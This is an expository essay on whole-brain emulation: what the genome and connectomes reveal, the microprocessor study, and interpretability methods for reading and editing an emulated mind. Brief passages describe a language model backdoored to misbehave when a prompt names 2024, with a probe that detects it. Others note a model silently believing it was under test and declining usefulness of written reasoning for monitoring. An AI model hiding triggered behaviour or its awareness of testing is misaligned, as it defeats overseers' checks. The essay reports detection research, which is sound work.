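The genome is not quite a strict limit, since the cell that reads the DNA and the womb also supply information. Evolution could not have stored any of the brain's design in the constants of physics, because it cannot adjust them. A participant in the forum exchange *The DNA can give us an upper bound on the information needed* suggested that part of the design might be there, in which case there would be no limit at all. Much of the genome is repetitive or unrelated to brains, which lowers the limit. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has estimated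 that the genome would compress to about 50 megabytes.

A short recipe can still be very hard to understand. Hanson replied to the counting argument that even 100 megabytes can hold a great deal of complexity, and that if it is tangled object code, people could take a very long time to figure it out. Smigrodzki guessed that the change from chimpanzee to human intelligence might need as little as 9 kilobytes. Even if he is right, those 9 kilobytes modify a much longer program, and they would be of little use to somebody who doesn't understand that program.

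Understanding how the brain learns would not be enough to understand a grown brain. Smigrodzki compared the brain to AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten one of the world's best Go players. He expected a description of its learning algorithm to be many times shorter than a description of the network after it had played millions of games. But reading the algorithm doesn't explain why the trained network picks one move over another, and the same would be true of the cortex. Byrnes likewise expects an emulation's learning algorithms to be readable but not its memories and beliefs. Some of the wiring is accidental, though nobody knows how much, and many different arrangements would work equally well, so there is less to understand than the full wiring list contains.

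Smigrodzki also expected progress because a running emulation would let neuroscientists work more like programmers. Altering a mouse's genes and observing the effects takes six months to two years, while a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a forum discussion, goes further and predicts that researchers could run "tens of thousands or billions" of inexpensive experiments and would soon know much more about how structure produces function.

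The experiments may not be so cheap at first. At the $8,000 to $40,000 an hour estimated for an early human emulation, one minute of experience would cost at least $130. Ten thousand one-minute experiments would cost over $1 million, which a laboratory might afford, but a billion would cost over $130 billion. Experiments on small pieces of the brain would be much cheaper. The forecast also assumes that enough experiments will eventually produce an explanation.

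### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that assumption by applying standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers already understood completely. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had imagined something similar. In one example, a neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and learns which parts the screen needs, but not how a computer works.

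Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A near-identical version ran the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing, to produce a connectome of the chip. Because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, the group could turn the connectome into a simulation that ran real games, in effect a small emulation with a perfect model of each unit. The simulation recorded the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, about 1.5 gigabytes a second.

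The chip's "behaviours" were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so Jonas and Kording studied ten seconds of each game starting up. They knew what a good explanation of the chip would look like. The chip reads an instruction from memory and decodes it. It may then send numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, which adds them, and save the result. Then it repeats the cycle. Engineering students can also explain how the arithmetic unit is built from adders, the adders from logic gates, and the gates from transistors.

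The first test copied lesion studies, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases, stopped every game in 1,560, stopped two games in 200, and stopped just one in 186. None of those last 186 transistors is specific to a particular game. They belong to simple components such as adders, which one game happened to need in its first moments and another did not. But a neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of them were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

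Jonas and Kording next tried tuning curves. Neuroscientists often plot how fast a neuron fires against some feature of what the animal sees, and if the two are closely related, they call the neuron tuned to that feature. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike, and plotted the spikes against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors had strong, tidy tuning to brightness, but none of the five they displayed was directly involved in setting it. The activity of these transistors probably differed from one stage of the game to the next, as brightness did.

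The correlations between transistors also resembled those between real neurons. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated each transistor as independent failed badly at predicting how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists often hope that this combination of weak correlations between pairs and strong ones across groups will reveal how neurons interact, but the chip produces it even though its transistors interact in very simple ways.

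Other methods did a little better. Software that sorted transistors by their wiring picked out those that hold data between steps and those that control certain registers, although physically the chip has only one type of transistor. Averaging activity across whole regions produced rhythms much like brain waves, but these rhythms were by-products of the computing. Another method tested whether activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It found some real connections, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying patterns, two tracked the chip's clock and another tracked whether the chip was reading or writing memory. The chip uses these signals, but finding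 them doesn't explain how it runs a program.

The recordings were complete and accurate, so more data of the same kind would not have helped. One problem was that every game used much of the chip at once, so no experiment isolated a single operation. Another was that the analyses ignored the instructions in the game cartridge, which can make the same adder calculate a score at one moment and a character's position the next. The methods also provided no way to find levels of organisation, such as gates within adders within an arithmetic unit. Jonas and Kording note that they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them.

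### Replies to the study

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from the 6502 processor, which a few engineers designed over a few years. Brains evolved, do many things in parallel, and often work around damage that would stop a chip. Most of these differences should make brains harder to analyse, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on them.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, points out that the microprocessor study left out an important kind of experiment: stimulating small groups of parts to see what happens. An engineer could learn how one transistor works by varying its voltages, then discover the logic gates by doing the same with a handful of transistors, and then move on to adders. Combined with the wiring diagram, these experiments might eventually lead to a full explanation of the chip. An emulation would be very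 well suited to this approach because researchers could set any neuron to any state.

Benster acknowledges that doing this to a brain is difficult because nobody knows what its modules are, or whether it has a neat hierarchy. He describes an experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on zebrafish larvae. The researchers moved stripes beneath each fish to make it feel that it was drifting, recorded nearly all its neurons as it swam to stay in place, and then destroyed small groups of neurons with a laser. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected, but destroying one area that seemed important for swimming made fish swim more often. Neurons that are active during a task may not be necessary for it, and removing them tends to change the behaviour slightly, whereas removing a transistor often stops the chip from working.

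*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers should first study an animal's behavior closely enough to work out which steps a task requires, and then look for those steps in the brain. Studying the brain alone would be like trying to learn chess by examining the wood the pieces are made of. This approach suits human emulations better than worm emulations, because psychologists have studied human memory, language and reasoning for more than a century. Researchers could also repeat a test from the same saved state, which would give them some of the control that Jonas and Kording lacked over the chip's instructions, although nobody can make a human mind do only one thing at a time.

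They also proposed testing methods on systems whose workings are already known before trusting them on brains. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022), a paper on hearing, endorsed this idea, and a version of it now exists for emulation. In 2025 Carboncopies, a research group that promotes brain emulation, presented a "Brain Emulation Challenge" that uses artificial brains of known structure and resembles the test of scanning software Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested. So far the challenge tests whether researchers can copy a brain correctly, which is easier than testing whether they can explain one.

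### What complete wiring has explained in small animals

People who make connectomes disagree about how much these maps explain. Jain and Lichtman (2026) call the connectome the "foundational blueprint" of brain function. But a team that had mapped every connection in a tiny volume of brain tissue wrote, in a paper quoted in *Reconstructing a brain* (2015), that although such methods describe a system more completely, they "do not necessarily make understanding the system any easier".

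Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986. By 2017 they also knew its genome and all its cell types, but Krakauer and colleagues described the understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour as "frustratingly incomplete". A 2023 experiment by Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton helps explain why. They used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time while recording many of the others, and found that signals often spread differently from what the wiring predicted. This is partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses, and the map doesn't show this signalling. So understanding the worm is already difficult at the level of the unit models, before anyone asks what the circuits are for.

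The clearest success is a circuit that keeps track of which way a fruit fly is facing. In *What can be inferred from a ring in the fly brain?*, Elber-Dorozko (2026) traces how researchers found it. In 1990 experimenters reported neurons in rats that fire depending on which way the head points. In 1996 a theorist proposed that such neurons could work as a "ring attractor", a network whose stable states form a circle, with one state for each direction. The network stays in its current state until the animal turns or sees a landmark, and it can represent only one direction at a time. Researchers later found that flies have an actual ring of neurons in the middle of the brain. A single patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, and its position matches the fly's heading. Mineault notes that the connections between the neurons explain how turning moves the patch.

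Mice also have neurons that track head direction, but these aren't visibly arranged in a ring. Researchers recorded a group of them in the thalamus and used a mathematical method to reduce their combined activity to a few dimensions, where it formed a circle. Position on the circle closely matches the mouse's heading. But no one can tell from a neuron's location which direction it will prefer, and the neurons are mixed in with others that do different things. Elber-Dorozko therefore finds the evidence from the fly much more convincing. It is hard to see why evolution would have arranged the fly's neurons in a ring, in order of direction, unless they were for tracking direction. Some of the mouse neurons might follow heading only as a by-product of another job.

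The microprocessor study supports this caution, because a similar method found the chip's clock but did not explain how the chip works. Human cortex is probably more like the mouse case than the fly case. Even in the fly, researchers had the theory years before the map, so they knew what to look for.

Researchers can also predict what neurons do from their wiring, without a theory of the whole circuit. Philip Shiu's fly model correctly identified neurons that respond to sugar and neurons that a fly needs to start feeding. Shiu and his colleagues also used the model to predict which neurons would trigger the feeding movement, then tested the predictions by activating those neurons with light in living flies. The model predicted how tastes would interact, such as bitter suppressing the response to sweet, and it identified a small group of neurons that make a fly clean its antennae. These predictions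 were about named cells, but the researchers had to know beforehand which neurons sense sugar and which move the mouthparts.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues needed a different kind of prior knowledge to model the fly's visual system in 2024. Mineault compares the wiring behind the fly's eye to a convolutional neural network, an artificial network that applies the same small circuit to every part of an image. Lappalainen's team built a network with the measured connections of 64 cell types, then trained it to detect movement in video by adjusting only the unknown properties of the neurons and strengths of the synapses. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements of real fly neurons from 26 earlier studies, although the team had not trained it on any recordings of neurons. The method worked because someone had already guessed that this part of the brain detects motion, but no one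 can yet name such a task for most of the human cortex.

The newest maps, such as the 2026 map of the male fly, make more experiments of this kind possible. But Mineault still considers it an unsolved research problem to get a working loop from sensation to movement in an unaltered connectome.

The methods of neuroscience recovered only fragments of the chip's circuits, even though its parts were fully understood. Researchers still don't fully understand the worm's parts. The fly's compass is an understood circuit, and the mouse's is a promising candidate for one. Shiu's model shows which neurons take part in feeding and grooming circuits, while Lappalainen's goes further by suggesting what individual neurons contribute to seeing motion. Nobody has yet worked out the design of a whole brain, even the worm's, which has only 302 neurons.

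## Tools for reading an emulated mind

Researchers have explained little of even small brains, partly because living tissue limits the experiments they can do. An emulation would remove most of those limits. People have also spent years building tools for the similar problem of working out what happens inside artificial neural networks. The aim in both cases is legibility, which is how well people or their tools can identify what a part of a mind represents or does and predict the effects of changing it.

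The prediction matters most, because a description can sound right and be wrong. Suppose researchers decide that a certain group of neurons in an emulated woman's temporal lobe supplies the names of people she sees. Before silencing the group, they should write down what they expect to happen. She should still recognise her sister and remember where she works, but be unable to name her, and silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons should have no such effect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, give a formula for scoring explanations in this way:

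utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If forecasters who have read the explanation get 80% of their predictions right, and forecasters who know only ordinary psychology get 65%, the explanation's utility is 0.15. Barez and colleagues apply the formula to a network's behaviour on new inputs. Predicting the effect of an untried intervention is harder because general knowledge of how people behave helps less.

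A researcher could easily cheat on this test by making the change in a copy of the emulation and watching what happens, so the forecast has to come from the explanation alone. Explanations would still be worth having, because nobody could try every change in every situation, and each trial would cost money and subject a person to an experiment.

An explanation can also predict well but be incomplete. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a network's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, when the circuit is in the other 70%. They want researchers to say how much of the network they examined, and to check that a finding holds after changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the question.

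### Experiments that only an emulation allows

Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why studying artificial neural networks, as he does, is much easier than neuroscience. He can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise, and return later to the same unchanged neurons. Recordings from living animals last minutes to hours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and calcium imaging, a common method, often takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, too few to follow individual spikes. Olah also knows the strength of every connection and can switch any neuron off or force it on. His colleagues can study the same network, so when one identifies a car detector in an image classifier, the others can build on the finding.

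An emulation would have all of these advantages but lack some others on Olah's list. Image classifiers reuse the same connection strengths across the whole picture, so early vision in one well-studied network involves only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to examine one at a time. The first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million. Olah can also start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen neuron, so whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron respond. This requires calculating how a tiny change in each pixel would alter the response, which is difficult for a neuron that either fires or doesn't. Researchers can replace the firing threshold with a smooth approximation, but its errors would build up over a long run. Olah was also glad to avoid the moral questions of animal research, but experiments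 on an emulated person would raise harder ones.

Researchers could pause an emulation in mid-thought and save its complete state as a snapshot. They could silence part of the hippocampus for ten minutes and then restore it exactly, which no surgeon can do. They could also start two identical copies from the same snapshot, change one thing in one of them, and compare what happens in each.

These comparisons are difficult. To rerun an emulation exactly, the software must reuse the same random numbers and inputs and do its arithmetic in the same order on every chip, because rounding differences could change the later activity of a chaotic network. For the same reason, silencing a single unimportant neuron might eventually change the timing of spikes all over the brain. Different answers from one pair of copies are therefore weak evidence that the silenced neuron matters to the answer. Researchers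 would need to run many pairs with different random noise and compare the averages.

Suppose the woman says "yes" to a question half the time, and a change raises this by five percentage points. With n runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n). Reducing this to two points, so that the effect stands out clearly, takes 1,250 runs of each version. At ten seconds a run, the 2,500 runs add up to about seven hours of experience. At the estimated $8,000 to $40,000 an hour for an early human emulation, the experiment would cost between $56,000 and $280,000. Putting 2,500 short questions to a language model costs a few dollars.

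### How much there would be to record

Suppose researchers note, every millisecond, whether each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has fired. Each note takes one bit, so the total is

86 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 8.6 × 10¹³ bits per second, or about 11 terabytes per second

Nearly all of those bits would be zeros. Storing only the spikes, each recorded as the time since the same neuron's previous spike, would take less space. Twelve bits are enough for gaps of up to four seconds. A neuron that fires once a second needs 12 bits a second instead of 1,000, and one that fires five times a second needs 60. The total falls by a factor of 17 to 83, to between 0.13 and 0.65 terabytes a second. A full day would fill between 11 and 56 petabytes, which is several times the size of a snapshot.

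A record of spikes alone leaves out voltages, chemicals and the strengths of synapses. Recording a 5-bit strength for all 170 trillion synapses every millisecond would take over 100 petabytes a second, so researchers would have to log only the changes. If reruns are exact, they could instead keep one snapshot and a record of everything the emulation saw and heard, then recreate any moment by running it again. Each rerun would take as much computation as the original, so they would probably store the periods they study most.

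### Decoding a variable from activity

The simplest way to read a mind from a recording is to train a small program, called a probe, to recognise something in it. Suppose researchers want to know whether the emulated woman finds a face familiar. Let h be a list of how fast each neuron in some group is firing, averaged over 50 milliseconds. The probe turns this into an estimate ŷ:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

W contains a weight for each neuron, b is a constant, and g converts the result into a probability. The researchers show her photographs of friends and strangers, adjust W and b until the probe gives the right answers, and then test the probe on new photographs.

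A probe can give a weight to each of a brain's billions of neurons, and with that many weights it can fit almost anything. Researchers can guard against this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference between the two probes' accuracy shows how much of the original probe's success comes from the brain's activity rather than the probe's flexibility.

Even a good probe shows only that information is present, as Barez and colleagues stress. The brain might never use it, just as some transistors in the microprocessor study tracked the brightness of pixels without setting it. To find out, researchers can remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. If w is the direction in which the probe reads familiarity, they replace h with

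h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which leaves the rest of the activity alone. If the woman can no longer tell friends from strangers, the information probably mattered. If she still can, she may be relying on another copy of it elsewhere.

This subtraction is easy in an artificial network, where activity is a list of ordinary numbers, but researchers can't subtract part of a spike. They would have to alter the neurons' inputs to change how likely they are to fire. Brain areas also feed back into one another, so other areas might restore the missing information within milliseconds, and researchers would have to keep removing it. Learning could gradually change w, so a probe might need regular retraining.

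Probes can still be useful as alarms. Barez and colleagues describe a test on a language model that researchers had trained to misbehave only when a prompt gave the year as 2024. Other researchers compared the model's activity when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the average difference as a probe. The probe separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect, although they had built it without examples of the trigger. They attributed this to a very large difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt, which an emulated person's hidden intentions might not produce.

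### Swapping activity between runs

Activation patching tests causes more directly, by taking the activity of some part in one run and putting it into another. Suppose that in run 1 the woman sees a stranger and in run 2 she sees her sister, and let M be the probability that she says she knows the person. The researchers repeat run 1, but make a group of neurons S fire exactly as it did in run 2. The share of the difference that S carries is

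R = (M(run 1 with S from run 2) − M(run 1)) / (M(run 2) − M(run 1))

If M is 0.1 for the stranger, 0.9 for the sister and 0.7 after the swap, then R = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. R can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unreliable when M differs little between the two original runs.

To measure whether S is necessary for the ability, researchers replace its activity with something neutral and see how much of the ability is lost. To measure whether S is sufficient, they neutralise everything else and see how much of the ability remains. The second test works in some artificial networks, but in a brain it would silence the cells that keep the person awake, so researchers could neutralise only the areas near S.

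Timing causes another problem. A standard language model processes each word through a fixed series of layers, so an experimenter can swap the activity of one layer and watch the effect on later ones. Brain areas, however, exchange signals continuously. Activity copied from run 2 might arrive at the wrong moment for the rest of the brain in run 1, and the mixture could be a state that no brain would reach by itself. The signals that S sends out would also return to S, where the forced activity would block their effects. The unusual activity would also change the emulation's synapses. Researchers could freeze the rules that update synapses during the test, or delete the copy afterwards if they thought that was acceptable.

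Barez and colleagues report a similar difficulty in language models that send each piece of text through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Swapping activity at one layer can change which experts later layers use, which makes the swap's direct effect hard to separate from the effect of the rerouting. Attention may cause similar trouble in brains, since it changes which signals get through.

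### Sparse dictionaries

Probing and patching both require a guess about what to look for. Sparse dictionary learning tries to find the variables automatically. It is useful because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, in brains as well as in artificial networks. The method assumes that activity is a mixture of many simple patterns, called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. A sparse autoencoder, the usual version for language models, learns to take each activity list h, work out a much longer list z of how active each feature is, and rebuild h from it. Training minimises, on average,

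L = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

D is the dictionary, with one column for each feature's pattern. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D must have a fixed length, or training could shrink the second term without making z sparser, by making every number in z tiny and every pattern in D huge. People or language models then label each feature based on what activates it.

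The idea was familiar in neuroscience long before anyone applied it to language models, and it already works on some real neurons. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a Harvard method called DUNL that handles spikes directly. It treats a neuron's expected firing rate as a sum of short standard responses, each triggered by an event at some moment and with some strength:

r(t) = Σₖ Σᵢ aₖᵢ · κₖ(t − tₖᵢ)

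Here κₖ is the shape of response k, and tₖᵢ and aₖᵢ are the time and strength of its i-th occurrence. Ba's group used this to split the activity of individual dopamine neurons into one component for how valuable an event is and another for how noticeable it is. The group also detected when whisker movements stimulated neurons in the thalamus and picked out different responses to smells in the olfactory cortex. Ba still asks whether these are the true components, since a person has to label them.

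*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) put a sparse autoencoder inside an artificial network that predicts a mouse's pupil position and running speed from recordings of its visual cortex. The resulting features describe the network, and they describe the mouse only to the extent that the two work alike.

A single dictionary for a whole human brain would be too large to build. With eight features for each of 86 billion neurons, D would contain about 6 × 10²² numbers. Researchers would have to build a separate dictionary for each small region, and would tend to miss features spread across several regions. Dictionaries also go wrong in known ways. In a badly tuned one, between 10% and 50% of the features may almost never activate. Others duplicate each other, and training again from a different random start can produce different features. Barez and colleagues also warn that a dictionary can rebuild activity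 accurately without copying the computation that produced it.

Learning would make a dictionary go out of date, but comparing dictionaries could show what had changed. Researchers already compare versions of a language model from before and after training. One way is to start each new dictionary from the previous one so that the features stay matched. Doing the same with monthly snapshots might show what an emulated person had learned, or whether their personality had changed.

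### Tracing a chain of causes

A full explanation has to show how one step leads to the next. One of the best examples from language models is how a small model continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C using two attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. The first head copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. When B appears again, the second head locates the position with that trace and copies the word there, C, as the prediction. Removing these heads damages the model's ability to continue the pattern, and in a two-layer model the pair is enough to produce it, though larger models do something more complicated.

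To trace a chain like this in an emulation, researchers would find parts whose activity matters, patch the connections between them one at a time, and check that each step has its predicted effect. An average human neuron has about 2,000 outgoing synapses, so about 8 billion possible chains of three synapses start from it. Many chains also loop back. A common way to handle loops is to treat each neuron at each moment as a separate item, but half a second of thought would then involve 43 trillion items. So researchers would have to work with groups of neurons instead, and choose the right groups.

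Recurrent language models, which carry a running memory from word to word, are a closer test case for brain emulations than ordinary language models are. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have applied some tools to them with varying success, but that nobody has settled how to trace causes through repeated updates to the memory. Explanations of much simpler networks can also fall short. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn a family of mathematical operations. The next year another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered its own, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete.

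### A working model of mouse vision

The best test so far of these kinds of tools on real cortex comes from mice. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. They trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, then kept its core fixed and fitted only the outer parts to each new mouse. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the typical correlation between predicted and real responses passed 0.65, where 1 is the best that noise allows. A network trained on that mouse alone needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well.

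The model also predicted responses to moving dots and drifting stripes, which it had not been trained on. Wang and colleagues used it to estimate the line angle that each neuron responds to most strongly, then checked the estimates against recordings from the animals. For the 11% of neurons that were most selective for angle, the typical error was 4 degrees.

The researchers then applied the model to the mouse whose cubic millimetre of cortex the MICrONS consortium had mapped. For each neuron, the model learned 512 numbers describing which visual features drive it. Using only those numbers, a simple classifier identified which of 11 anatomical types a neuron belonged to 32% of the time (9% by chance) and which of four visual areas it came from 68% of the time (25% by chance). The model was not trained on anatomical data, so this is evidence that a neuron's function is related to its anatomy,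 although the classifier got most cell types wrong.

Researchers can still use the model after the tissue is gone, so they can run experiments on it that would be too long for a live mouse. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* examines neurons whose receptive fields seem to have a fixed part and a variable part. The researchers kept the variable part of each neuron's preferred image, filled the fixed part with 10,000 random crops from natural images, and used a predictive model to estimate each response.

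But the mouse model is a simulation, with no real neurons or synapses. It can predict how a cell will respond to a new video, but it wasn't built to predict what would happen if someone silenced a neighboring cell. It covers only part of the visual system, in mice passively watching a screen. For an emulation, a model like this would be most useful for finding promising experiments with little computation before running them on the emulation itself.

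### What the tools have achieved in language models

Some of the newest tools describe a language model's activity in plain words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activity list into text and another to turn the text back into activity. The closer the rebuilt activity is to the original, the more the text must have captured. The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before its release. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and confirmed them by other methods.

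This would be hard to do for a brain, because both translators begin as copies of the language model, which already works with text and with that kind of activity. The emulated person might serve as a substitute. Researchers could put activity recorded from one copy of her into another and ask the second copy what has come to mind.

Progress on complete explanations has been slower. Many behaviours remain unexplained, and the most detailed methods need too much computation to use on the largest models. Tools may also fail on unfamiliar inputs, sometimes without any sign. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking models down fully into understandable parts, towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey gives urgency as the main reason, so this isn't evidence that full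 explanation is impossible. It does suggest that people who can run almost any experiment on a network still expect to rely on partial explanations for some time.

An emulation's owners would probably hand much of the work of reading it to AI agents, which can already plan and run interpretability experiments. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that forms hypotheses and tests them with a library of 32 methods. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents proposed rival explanations for a feature and tried to distinguish between them, which produced sharper explanations than asking a model once.

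Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found less benefit. They gave an agent parts of language models that human experts had explained in six earlier studies, and asked it to work out what each part did. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per part and came fairly close to the experts' answers, but a model that saw a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well. The agent also seemed to remember at least one of the published answers, and could guess others from the task without any experiments. Some of the experts' answers were doubtful too. They had labelled one part as attending to the previous word, but it attended most to that word in only 42% of 150 examples.

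For an emulated brain there would be no published answers to remember, so the agents would have to rely on their experiments, where they are currently weakest. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that the stronger models usually start with hypotheses grounded in the evidence and fail mainly when they try to validate them. Agents are improving quickly, but they would need to improve at prediction and testing, which legibility depends on.

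### The emulation's own testimony

An emulated person could also tell researchers what she was thinking. This would be easy, and researchers could record her brain activity as she pictured a beach or recalled an argument on request, then train probes on the recordings. But people are often wrong about why they do things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and some justified their choice with features of the face they had rejected.

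People report what they are thinking more reliably than why they are thinking it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in AI. They developed a "lens" that identifies the words a model is ready to output at each point in its processing, and found a small set of internal patterns that the model can report and use in flexible reasoning. Far more processing happens outside that set. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude names what is in the set when asked what it is thinking about, and is less able to report the rest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) later found, in *Circuits Updates*, that noisy data had distorted the lens, and released a version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

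With an emulation, researchers could check testimony against the facts. They could offer the stockings to a thousand copies from the same snapshot, change the order for half of them, measure how much position mattered, and then ask the copies why they chose as they did. Repeating this for many kinds of decision would show which of the person's explanations to trust. It wouldn't show whether she was being honest about the rest, and she would have reasons to be careful about what she said if her owners might edit or delete her.

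### Whether language models are easier to read

The 2026 costing of human emulation argues that people can already see into language models much better than they could into an emulated person, and that changes to an emulated person would probably be harder to interpret. This is right as far as the tools are concerned. Nearly all the methods described here were developed on language models, whose connections usually stay fixed while they run, whose layers work in a known order, and whose activity is easy to adjust in small steps. Experiments on language models also cost thousands of times less than experiments on an emulated person would.

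The argument is weaker when it comes to interpreting the findings. Neuroscientists already know roughly what many brain areas and cell types are involved in, while researchers start without comparable knowledge of a new language model. Researchers studying an emulation could also draw on what psychologists know about people, and on having the same kind of mind themselves. Language models have had one large advantage, because they write out much of their reasoning, while an emulated person would do most of her thinking silently. That advantage is shrinking. Lindsey notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model.

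## Ways to edit an emulated mind

An emulation would be easy to change, because every voltage and synapse in it is a number that somebody could overwrite. A participant in *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* points out that engineers could set the number of receptors on any cell and rewire what the emulated person finds pleasant or painful. Improving an emulation would not be as easy as the participant infers, because most possible changes to a brain would do nothing useful, and finding one that does what the emulation's makers want would be hard.

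An edit is a change to an emulation's states, connections or rules that aims at a stated effect. It succeeds if it has that effect, leaves the rest of the mind alone, works in new situations, and lasts. Suppose a dog once attacked an emulated woman, and she has panicked at the sight of dogs ever since. Switching off her whole amygdala, a part of the brain that is essential for learning fear, might stop the panic, but she might also stop being afraid of traffic. Teaching her to stay calm with one dog in one room might do no harm, but she might still panic when she met a different dog in a park. If the software only held certain neurons silent, the panic could return as soon as it stopped doing so.

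Editors could never fully check that they had left the rest of an emulated mind unchanged, because a person has too many memories and skills to test. If they tested 1,000 abilities unrelated to the edit, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a change, about 50 abilities would seem different even after a harmless edit. The editors would have to repeat those tests on fresh copies to rule out false alarms.

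### Why finding a memory is not enough

Knowing where a mind stores something may not be enough to know where to change it. An experiment on language models gave early evidence of this. Researchers had been locating facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that starts by scrambling the model's activity. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared these locations with the layers where editing worked best. The tracing results did not help in choosing which layer to edit when replacing an old fact with a new one, and researchers could change a fact by editing weights far from where tracing had located it. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

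That study is now history, and its models were much weaker than today's. More recent experiments have used activation steering, which leaves a model's weights alone and changes its activity while it runs:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the model's activity at some layer, d is a pattern that stands for a concept, and α is the strength of the push. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) took their patterns from sparse autoencoders and pushed five 2024 models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families towards concepts unrelated to the question. Weak pushes had little effect and strong ones produced nonsense, so the researchers adjusted each push until the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged between 88 and 92.

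In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The new answer scored 75, although it included an irrelevant law of optics. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly recovered like this in 3.8% of its responses, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised its rate to 14.8%.

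Even a pattern with a clear label can be a clumsy way to change what a model does. An emulated person might also be better than these models at noticing a strange thought and putting it aside, which would make her harder to steer. The 3.8% includes only recoveries the model put into words, so it may miss others.

### Settings that act like drugs

The coarsest edit changes one setting across the whole brain, such as how strongly every receptor of a certain type responds. This imitates a drug, so editors could start from what doctors know about the drug's effects. Unlike doctors, they could also restrict the change to one region or reverse it within a millisecond.

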